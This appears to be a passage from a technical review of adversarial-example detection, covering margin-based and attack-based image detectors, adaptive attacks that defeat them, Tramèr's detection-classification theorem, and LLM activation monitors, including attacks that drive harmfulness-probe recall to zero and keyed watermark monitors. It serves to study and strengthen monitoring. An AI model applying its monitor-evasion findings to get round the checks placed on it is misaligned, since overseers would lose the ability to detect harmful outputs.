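Full certification requires a valid $L$ for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues had one for SortNet, which is built to guarantee that $L = 1$. For SortNet, the threshold $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ provably catches every attack within the budget, and the false positive rate was 10.5% at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. They report that this is much better than refusing every input that SortNet's own robustness guarantee doesn't cover, which gave a false positive rate of 86% at a budget of 0.5. In theory, however, the two rules are the same, since that guarantee also compares the margin with $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$. The difference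 in false positive rates presumably comes from how the researchers computed the bounds.

On ordinary networks, the proof covers an attack only if the estimate $L'$ is at least as large as the value the attack required. On the normally trained VGG16, this held for 62% to 83% of successful attacks, depending on the detector and budget. Checking this condition requires both the original and the attacked image, so researchers can do it in an experiment, but an operator cannot tell which alarms in live use the proof covers. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of attacks the proof covers on the adversarially trained model. That model's low false positive rate is the best evidence for this view, but it is an empirical result without a reported guarantee from the proof that motivates the view.

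### Attack as Defense

Testing an input by attacking it is an older idea. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) started from the observation that training pushes normal images away from the decision boundary, while attackers, who want the smallest visible change, tend to stop just after crossing it. The paper checked this with a score that estimates the smallest change needed to alter the model's answer. The score averaged 0.39 for normal CIFAR-10 images, 0.03 for images from an attack that takes many small steps, and 0.0005 for images from an attack that searches for the smallest possible change. An attack that takes a single large step often overshoots the boundary, and its images scored 0.27, not far below normal ones.

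Computing this score took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so the detector instead runs a standard attack on each input and counts the steps needed to change the model's answer. In one test on CIFAR-10, attacked images needed an average of 14 queries to the model, while normal images needed 65. One version of the detector learns the usual number of steps from normal images only and flags inputs that need unusually few.

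On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 for the single-step attack to above 0.99 for the attack that searches for the smallest change. Zhao and colleagues attributed the low figure to a weak model, which classified only 80.3% of test images correctly and whose answers on normal images were easy to change. They suggested adversarial training as a remedy.

Their experiment on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model shows why the two defences might work well together. They used an attack with an adjustable target for how far past the decision boundary to go, and capped the total change at a Euclidean length of 1.6. When the attack stopped right at the boundary, it fooled the robust model 72% of the time, but the detector caught every success. Going further past the boundary to look less suspicious often required a larger change than the cap allowed. Even without the detector, the success rate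 fell to 21% at a medium setting and to zero at higher ones. With both defences in place, the attack succeeded no more than 3% of the time at any setting. Robust training leaves the attacker little room to fool the model while getting far enough from the boundary to evade the detector.

Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who directly raises the number of steps the detector needs. They considered such an attack infeasible because the step count doesn't change smoothly, so gradient-based methods cannot optimize it.

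In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared their refined detector with a later version of *Attack as Defense*, on 500 ImageNet photographs and an ordinary, non-robust classifier:

| Budget | Zhang and colleagues: attacks caught | False positives | *Attack as Defense*: attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
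| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

The newer detector was clearly better at small budgets. At 0.5 and above, it caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, so the choice depends on which error is worse. The false positive rate of *Attack as Defense* stays at 11.2% because its threshold does not depend on the budget. The comparison does not show which method would do better on a robust model.

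### Detection rate and unseen successes

Even if attacks on robust models are harder to detect, robust training can still leave a system safer, because fewer attacks succeed in the first place. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against each of two models:

| | Successful attacks | Flagged | Unseen | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Robust model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

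The detection rate falls from 90% to 40%, yet the number of successes that nobody sees falls from 50 to 30. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $d$ the share of successes that the monitor flags, the share of unseen successes is

$$s\,(1-d).$$

A study that reports only $d$ can make robust training look harmful when it helps. In this example, only 50 attacks succeeded against the robust model, so even with no monitor it could not have done worse than the ordinary one.

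Zhang and colleagues report how often attacks both fool the classifier and evade the detector when attackers try to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. With their simpler detector on ImageNet, 33.6% of these attacks fooled the classifier at a budget of 0.3, and the detector caught 91.6% of those, so 2.8% of all attempts succeeded undetected. At a budget of 1.0, 70.3% fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 98.8% of those, so only 0.8% of all attempts succeeded undetected.

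Robust training doesn't always do better on this measure. Attacks at the standard budget fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier almost every time. If a monitor caught 95.8% of them, as Lee and colleagues' detector did in their test, about 4 in 100 would go undetected. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection is still fooled on about 18 images in 100, so a monitor on that model would have to catch more than three-quarters of the successful attacks to do as well. A detector no better than chance would fall far short. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different attacks and the 95.8% rate applies to an attacker who ignores the monitor.

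The detection rate also matters in its own right if alarms have consequences. Suppose the operator blocks an attacker after the first alarm, and only successful attacks set off alarms. In the example, the attacker's first success has a 10% chance of going undetected on the ordinary model and a 60% chance on the robust model, although succeeding on the robust model takes about ten times as many attempts. A monitor that also flags failed attempts would help more on the robust model, where most attempts fail.

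*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes rejecting inputs that the model gets wrong instead of all attacked inputs, because a good robust model still classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. By that standard, flagging a failed attack is a mistake, although the flag is useful to an operator who wants to know about attackers.

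### False alarms, budgets and cost

A false positive rate of 32.2% is too high for most uses. With 10,000 normal inputs and 100 successful attacks, the detector would raise about 3,320 alarms, of which 3% would be real. It might still suit a system that can send a third of its inputs to a slower check, such as the human review of uploaded images that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. Even the 4.0% rate at the smallest budget is well above the 1% at which researchers often compare monitors.

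Better search cannot remove these false alarms. The practical detectors flag a normal image whenever an attack within the budget could change the model's answer, so a perfect search would flag every such image. For the most robust model in Bunzel's collection, that is at least 18% of normal images at the standard budget. To lower the false alarm rate to 1%, a model would have to be robust on 99% of normal images, and it would then have little need for a detector. This fits Tramèr's proof that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

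Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also covers only changes within the budget. An attacker who makes a larger change can end up deep inside the wrong class, with a wide margin. The budgets in their main experiments are small. When they limited the change to each pixel instead, the detector caught every attack on the ordinary VGG16 at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, but rejected 90.5% of normal images.

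These detectors have to run an attack on every input, whereas activation monitors add very little computation. The refined detector took 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image on a data-centre graphics card.

A more basic limitation is that the detectors of Zhang and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues use the model's output scores and how these respond to changes in the input, rather than its inner-layer activations. Their results suggest that successful attacks on robust models tend to lie close to a decision boundary, but not that an activation monitor would detect them.

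### Why a distance-based detector can fail on the same model

In EleutherAI's image experiment, a detector based on distance from normal activations did no better than chance on a robust model. This is compatible with the margin results, because an input can be close to a boundary without its activations being far from normal.

The class scores are weighted sums of the activations in the last layer before the output, so the margin depends on those activations only along the direction that separates the top class from the runner-up. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so ordinary variation in the other directions can hide a large deviation in this one. This happened in the two-class example when the monitor used all 100 weak features separately. A detector that used only the margin would still pick up a clear outlier.

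Pang and colleagues compared both kinds of detector on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, at a budget of 8/255. They asked how well each one separates wrong answers from right ones when every image is under attack:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to class means, one covariance matrix (method of Lee and colleagues) | 0.461 |
| Density of training activations nearby | 0.588 |
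| Distance to class means, one covariance matrix per class | 0.589 |
| Mixture of bell-shaped clusters | 0.607 |
| Estimated number of dimensions around the activations | 0.660 |
| Confidence of the output | 0.768 |

The distance-based detector did slightly worse than guessing, while the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer, was the best simple signal. The detector did just as badly on unattacked images, at 0.453, so its failure isn't specific to attacks. On this model, distance from the class means is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. EleutherAI asked a different question, whether a detector can tell attacked images from normal ones, so these results support its finding only indirectly.

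The margin argument partly explains why confidence is useful on robust models. In an ordinary network, scores can change so fast that an attacker reaches a confident wrong answer within the budget. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence on ordinary models completely failed to separate right answers on normal images from wrong answers under a strong gradient-based attack. On robust models, it separated them well enough that the researchers recommended it for detecting such attacks.

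The advantage nearly vanished for an attack that makes random changes without access to the model's internals. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models have overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training. The random attack's stopping rule might also explain it. The attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so even on an ordinary model it ends near the decision boundary, where low confidence makes it detectable.

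The activations of a robust model do contain this signal. Pang and colleagues used labelled images under attack to train a small network that predicts, from the model's last-layer activations, how much to discount the model's confidence. On its own, that network reached an AUROC of 0.765 against a similar attack, about as good as confidence and far above the distance-based detector. The network is in effect a probe trained with labels showing which answers were wrong, whereas an anomaly detector has no such guidance about which direction matters.

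An AUROC of 0.77 is still weak for a monitor. In a related test by Pang and colleagues, the robust model classified 53.6% of attacked images correctly. Rejecting its least confident answers, with the threshold set to lose 5% of the correct ones, raised accuracy on the remaining images only to 57.2%. These figures imply that the threshold caught about 18% of the wrong answers and left about 38 of every 100 attacked images misclassified and undetected.

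## The view that the attacker's knowledge of the monitor decides

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the detector. On the third view, such rates are a poor guide to security, whether or not the model is robust. The main evidence comes from image detectors, several of which had excellent scores until researchers designed attacks to evade them.

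### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built an early activation monitor for images by attaching a small second network to an inner layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They made an attacked copy of every training image, froze the classifier's parameters and trained the small network to tell the copies from the originals. This network is a probe, though much larger than a linear one. For most attacks it worked best on a middle layer, where the classifier has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps full spatial detail.

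The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of normal and attacked images, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that cut it below 10%. People could not see any of the changes these attacks made to the images. A detector trained on one attack usually recognized similar or weaker attacks, but often not stronger ones.

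Metzen and colleagues suggested a geometric reason for this success. Natural images lie in a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. If the boundary between two classes runs close to the manifold and nearly parallel to it, a small step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. A detector can learn to recognize steps in that direction. But this requires attacks to be fairly regular, and an attacker who can choose among many changes to an image may be able to avoid the regular ones.

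They also tested an attacker who knew the detector. The detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. After they retrained the detector on such attacks, its accuracy was above 70% at every setting they tried. They suggested that retraining may have left fewer inputs that fool both networks, or may only have made such inputs harder for the attacker's search to find. In the second case, a better search would defeat the detector again.

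### Ten detectors under adaptive testing

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers, including that of Metzen and colleagues. They distinguished three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector (this is a static attacker).
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector.
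- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. The researchers measured how much each detector helped by comparing how much an attacker had to change an image with and without it. Five detectors made no real difference, three made a slight one, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Metzen and colleagues' detector increased the average Euclidean length of the required change by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the attacked images still looked the same as the originals.

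Six of the ten detectors were also much less effective than their designers believed against an attacker who made no attempt to evade them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% against a stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of a normal digit image are almost always exactly zero, while attacks usually change them slightly. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

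Another detector estimated how common an image's last-hidden-layer activations were among training images of the same class, and flagged uncommon ones. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier, the nearest adversarial example had more typical activations than the original image in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to achieve this. So an attack can look normal to an activation monitor even without robust training, at least if the monitor measures normality poorly.

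Adaptive tests can also be too weak. One detector randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks how much the answers vary. It still caught 60% of attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They then defeated it with a better attack, but a team that stopped after the first attempt might have reported the detector as robust.

### The Mahalanobis detector

A year later, Lee and colleagues published the Mahalanobis detector described earlier. They chose the Mahalanobis distance because they expected a trained classifier's activations for each class to roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, with a different mean for each class but the same covariance. They expected this because, under such distributions, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form that a standard classifier's last layer computes.

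The full detector measures the distance to the nearest class at several layers and combines the results in a weighted sum. It also shifts each image slightly to reduce that distance before the final measurement, because this separated normal from abnormal images better. The weights come from training on examples of attacks, so the full version is not purely an anomaly detector.

The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The density detector combines the classifier's confidence with a detector based on the one that Carlini and Wagner found inadequate.

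| Attack | Density and confidence | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the single-step attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Many small steps | 0.823 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Steps to the nearest class boundary | 0.811 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Search for the smallest change | 0.559 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

On the last attack, the density detector was only slightly better than chance, while the Mahalanobis detector did very well. The activations did contain evidence of the attack, and the older measure had missed it. (The introduction to the paper gives 95.8% as the share of these attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate, the figure mentioned earlier. The results table lists the same number as an AUROC, so the share caught may have been lower.)

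None of these attacks tried to evade the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector against an attack that did, though on unusual images. Borji made large, visible changes to the images until people could no longer recognize them, but the model still classified them correctly. In a pilot with five participants, only 8% of their answers were right for the most heavily changed images.

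At a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal images, the detector caught all the changed images when the attacker ignored it and none when the attacker accounted for it. The model's answer stayed the same on essentially all the changed images. A second detector, fitted to different images, failed in the same way, so the attacker didn't need the exact detector. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifier with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks, detection again fell from 100% to 0%.

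This supports the third view, since robust training made no difference to either result. However, changes this large give the attacker far more room to adjust the activations than a budget of 8/255 would. For ordinary adversarial examples, Borji reports only a static test on the ordinary model, in which the detector caught 98%. The perfect static score on the robust model is consistent with EleutherAI's finding of chance-level detection, because an image that people can't recognize may be much further from normal than a successful small attack.

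Borji also found that a detector can wrongly look robust if its threshold is set on the same images used to fit it. With a threshold set this way, a version with a separate covariance for each class seemed to catch every adaptive attack, but it also flagged 77% of new normal images. With a correct threshold, it caught none of the adaptive attacks.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr proved that detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly are equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if the amount of computation is ignored. This holds even though the detector doesn't need to know what the image originally showed.

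Let the robust error $R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon}$ be the share of natural inputs on which a model with a detector is not robust at budget $\epsilon$, by the definition given earlier. For a classifier that cannot reject, $R_{\text{clf}}^{\epsilon}$ is the share of natural inputs with any wrong label within distance $\epsilon$. Then:

- From any detector with $R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon} = \beta$, one can construct a classifier with $R_{\text{clf}}^{\epsilon/2} \le \beta$.
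- From any classifier with $R_{\text{clf}}^{\epsilon/2} = \beta$, one can construct a detector with $R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon} \le \beta$.

A detector can be turned into a classifier that first runs the detector on the possibly attacked input $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

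Suppose the detector is robust on a natural input $x$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. The search must find something, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. Whatever the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and so within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A robust detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier is right.

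A classifier can be turned into a detector that rejects an input if any other input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. If the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on $x$, it labels every input within that distance of $x$ correctly, so the detector accepts $x$. Suppose an attacker then moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and reaches an input $\hat{x}$ that gets a wrong label. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. It gets the correct label because it is close to $x$, so its label differs from that of $\hat{x}$, and the detector rejects $\hat{x}$. (Detectors based on Lipschitz margins use almost the same rule, but search within $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/2$.) The detector also rejects normal images on which the classifier isn't robust.

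The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes, as Tramèr points out. A sender might encode "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can tell that something is wrong, because the result is neither 111 nor 000. But the receiver, who corrects errors by picking the nearest valid message, can correct only one flipped digit. If two flips turn 000 into 011, the nearest valid message is 111, which is wrong.

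### What ignoring the computing cost gives away

The exact search in the first construction is too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with up to nine options under a budget of 4/255, so there are up to about $10^{2931}$ images to check. A faster, approximate search might miss the inputs it needs to find. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and it doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a task where every robust classifier is too slow to use.

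Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would make classifiers more robust, but he doubts it. The construction uses no training data beyond what the detector used, and there is evidence that robust classifiers need more data. Adversarially trained models can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but are much less robust on new images. More computation when classifying an image would not obviously close that gap.

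The theorem also depends on a proper measure of distance, because the first proof adds two distances together, which isn't valid for every way of measuring a change. For example, Tramèr could not apply the theorem to stickers on an image when their size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. It doesn't directly cover jailbreaks either, because text has no agreed measure of this kind.

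### Detector claims that imply too much

Because the theorem turns a claim about detection into one about classification, it can expose detector results that are too good to be true. Tramèr used it to check 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he bounded the robust error by adding up the possible failures:

$$R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error on normal inputs}.$$

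One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and came with a classifier that was wrong on 5% of normal images. These error rates add up to 44%, so the system should be robust on at least 56% of images to attacks with a Euclidean budget of 4.0. By the theorem, a classifier with at least 56% accuracy should then exist at a budget of 2.0, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached only 10%. The detector's designers had tested it against adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak.

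The Mahalanobis detector's reported results imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against perturbations of 10/255, but the best classifier at the time reached 59%. Today, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection still falls short of 81%, even against smaller perturbations. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The results were usually inflated because the designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they applied to every attack.

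Results for systems with proven robustness closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier was provably right on 39% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The best such detector was provably robust on 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

The theorem applies to the model and monitor together, regardless of what the monitor reads or how the model was trained. It therefore supports the third view's warning about static tests, but it also makes robust training more important than that view implies. A more robust classifier can be turned into a more robust detector, and without more robust classifiers there is little reason to expect a detector that withstands every attack within the budget.

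### A detector trained against adaptive attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) design an image detector with adaptive attackers in mind from the start. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to give the original labels to images attacked to fool both networks. The alarm score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier picks.

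The verifier clearly outperformed detectors based on confidence or activations when attackers limited the change to each pixel and targeted each detector directly. The table gives its results against adaptive attackers on three sets of small images. The attack budgets are 8/255 per pixel and 3.0 in Euclidean length. The last two columns use a threshold that flags about 5% of normal images.

| Dataset | AUROC, per-pixel limit | Recall at 1% false positives, per-pixel limit | Attacks missed, per-pixel limit | Attacks missed, Euclidean limit |
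|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 22% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.81 | 25% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.80 | 29% | 51% | 38% |

The verifier was trained only on attacks with a per-pixel limit. On two of the three datasets, it missed almost every attack that used the other distance measure.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that most of the improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. The verifier learns to label attacked images correctly, so it is itself an adversarially trained classifier. Most of the improvement therefore still comes from robust training, but of the monitor instead of the model.

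Against an attacker who knows the defence, making the classifier robust seems to achieve more than adding a robust monitor to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is wrong on 7.0% of normal images, the verifier wrongly rejects 5.6%, and 57.2% of successful attacks get past the verifier. Depending on how much these errors overlap, the pair is robust on roughly 30% to 43% of images. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection classifies 75.28% correctly at the same budget without any monitor. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ.

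### Language models

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%. Some probe designs were more resistant, and hiding from monitors made the model worse at a hard coding task. This loss of performance could protect against misuse that needs the model's full ability, but it would help less where a simple answer is enough to cause harm.

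A theoretical result makes reading activations look more promising than checking prompts alone. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that read a prompt before the model does and run much faster than the model. It assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve. Under that assumption, there are harmful prompts for some language models that no such filter can tell from innocent ones, because only the model can do the computation needed to understand the harmful prompts.

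The proof uses an artificial model, so it doesn't show that filters fail on real ones. It also doesn't cover activation monitors, which can use the results of the model's own computation. Tramèr's theorem ignores how much computation is needed, whereas this one depends on it entirely. Together, they suggest that an activation monitor's advantage is that it can use what the model has already computed with little extra computation, though this access does not make it robust.

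### Monitors with a secret key

A defender who accepts the third view could try to keep the attacker from learning about the monitor, but keeping its parameters private isn't enough. Borji's second detector failed even though the attack didn't target it. In a test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector by Metzen and colleagues without access to the trained version. Their attacks evaded it 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with somewhat larger changes to the images. Detectors of the same type, trained on similar data, tend to learn much the same thing, so an attacker who knows the type can predict what a private copy will flag.

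*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) makes the monitor depend on a random secret. An ordinary probe uses a direction in the activations that already indicates harmfulness, and anyone with the same model and similar data can find it. Activation watermarking instead picks a random direction and trains the model to use it as a signal of harm.

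The operator first uses a secret key to draw a random direction $w_\ell$ for each monitored layer $\ell$. Further training then pulls the model's activations towards these directions when it writes a harmful response, and towards the opposite directions when it writes a harmless one. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs keeps its answers from changing much. To check a response, the monitor computes for each token $t$

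$$c_t = \sum_{\ell} \frac{h_{t,\ell}^{\top}\, w_\ell}{\lVert h_{t,\ell}\rVert\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert},$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the secret direction, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor averages $c_t$ over the response, with more weight on later tokens because harmful content tends to become more explicit as a response goes on, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

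The defence relies on the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.016. An attacker who knows how the operator draws the key therefore learns almost nothing about the direction itself.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original model and the whole monitoring method. The attacker also has unlimited computing power and can send the monitored model any number of prompts, but lacks the key and cannot learn whether a prompt set off an alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, adaptive attacks evaded the keyed monitor in 37% of cases, compared with 79% to 93% for three monitors without a key.

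The true gain may be smaller. Attacks that weren't designed to evade the keyed monitor still evaded it in 34% to 68% of cases, depending on the type of attack. A well-informed attacker can use these attacks too, so 37% is probably too low for the worst case. But the other monitors missed 75% to 90% of attacks of the type that evaded the keyed monitor most often.

The evasion rate also varied with the key, from 24% to 59% in the adaptive tests. The researchers suspect that some harmful responses produce only a weak signal with any key. If so, keeping the direction secret cannot protect against them, and the operator would need to train the model to produce a stronger signal.

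The assumption that the attacker never learns about alarms limits how an operator can use the monitor. If an alarm blocks the response or closes the account, the attacker can find out which prompts set it off. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who have this information. Their method is better suited to silent monitoring, in which the operator reviews flagged conversations later, than to blocking attacks as they happen.

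The extra training also lowered the model's scores by 2.2 percentage points on a programming benchmark and by 1.3 to 1.7 points on two mathematics benchmarks, though scores on some others barely changed. Replacing a leaked key would mean retraining the model, because the signal is built into its activations.

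## Whether robust training removes the internal traces of an attack

The first two views differ on whether an attack that fools a robust model produces activations like those of a normal input. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from two theories of adversarial examples, one about the space in which natural images lie and the other about how networks store features. Both theories suggest that robust training weakens the traces of an attack, but measurements on real networks have not settled whether any useful trace remains.

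### Changes along the data manifold and away from it

Any small change to an image has a part along the data manifold, the thin region where natural images lie, and a part at right angles to it. A change along the manifold gives another natural image, such as a bird with shorter wings, while a change off it gives an image no camera would produce, such as a bird covered in faint, patterned noise.

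Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define how much of a model's response comes from off-manifold changes. Let $f$ be the model's score for one class, $u$ a random change to the image $x$, and $P_x^{\perp}$ the operation that keeps only the off-manifold part of $u$. The model is $\rho$-off-manifold robust at $x$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P_x^{\perp}u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho.$$

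They then prove that for very small, normally distributed changes, this ratio is the same as the off-manifold share of the squared gradient, where the gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The reason is short. A very small change $u$ shifts the score by $\nabla f^{\top}u$, so noise with variance $\sigma^2$ produces an average squared shift of $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. The off-manifold part of the noise produces $\sigma^2\lVert P_x^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2$, and the ratio of the two is

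$$\frac{\lVert P_x^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

Most attacks on images follow the gradient. If $\rho$ is small, the gradient runs almost entirely along the manifold, so an attack mostly changes things that also vary among natural images. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier involve only the parts of an image that bear on its class, such as the bird and not the sky behind it. An attack on such a classifier has to change what the image shows, so the attacked image should produce much the same activations as a natural, though perhaps ambiguous, image.

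Robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike, so whether robust models have this property has to be tested. Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that a model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose off-manifold sensitivity without classifying less accurately. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 classifiers, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) to estimate the manifold. Ordinary models responded more to random off-manifold changes than to random changes along the manifold. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the off-manifold response and at first left the response along the manifold unchanged. Very strong robust training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply.

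This supports the idea but doesn't show that attacks on robust models stay close to the manifold. The researchers describe random changes of a fixed size, and there are far more off-manifold directions than directions along the manifold. Suppose the manifold had 100 dimensions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space. If a model responded equally to random changes of the same length in both kinds of direction, its gradient would still be 97% off-manifold by squared length. For that share to fall to 50%, the model would have to respond about 5.5 times as strongly to changes along the manifold as to off-manifold changes of the same length.

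### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, expect robust training to change less. In their account, training first pulls the boundary between two classes very close to the data manifold. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. An attack on an ordinary network only needs to cross a shallow dimple, so it moves the image almost at right angles to the manifold, and the change looks like noise.

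"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" argues that adversarial training just deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. This lengthens the off-manifold route to the boundary but leaves the route along the manifold about the same length, so the shortest attack becomes a mixture of the two. That would explain why attacks on robust models partly resemble the target class. But an attacker can still use the old off-manifold direction with a somewhat larger perturbation.

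Their measurements on photographs used ordinarily trained networks. In one example, they split an attack that made a classifier label a plane as a ship into a part along the manifold and a part off it. The part along the manifold coloured the grass blue, like the sea, but barely affected the classifier's scores. The off-manifold part was almost enough to change the label by itself. Their only demonstration that adversarial training deepens the dimples is an artificial example with a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space.

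The two accounts agree that the distance to the boundary along the manifold, $a$, changes little under moderate robust training. They differ on how far the off-manifold distance, $b$, grows. If the boundary is flat near the image, the off-manifold share of the shortest attack's squared length is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With $a = 3$ and some illustrative values of $b$, the shortest attack looks like this:

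| Off-manifold distance $b$ | Length of shortest attack | Length of its off-manifold part | Off-manifold share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 99.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 6 | 2.68 | 1.20 | 20% |

The off-manifold share of the attack falls as the model becomes more robust, but the off-manifold part is six times as long in the last row as in the first, because a successful attack has to be larger. The last column also gives the share of the change in the model's score that comes from the off-manifold part. If the inner layers respond in the same way as the score, a monitor that reads the robust model would find weaker traces. But the attacked image could be less normal than one made to fool a less robust model, so a monitor that reads a second, ordinary network might still detect it.

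### Interference between features

The other theory starts from superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$, so that the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The features cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading off feature $j$ also picks up some of the others:

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^{\top}v_i.$$

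The sum on the right is interference. Natural inputs keep it small because they activate few features at a time. But suppose 50 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them at a strength of 0.2. Each adds 0.02, so together they add 1.0, and the network responds as if feature $j$ were present even though $a_j$ is zero.

An attack of this kind leaves a trace because natural inputs rarely activate so many of these features at once. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks exploiting interference will generally lie off the manifold of natural inputs.

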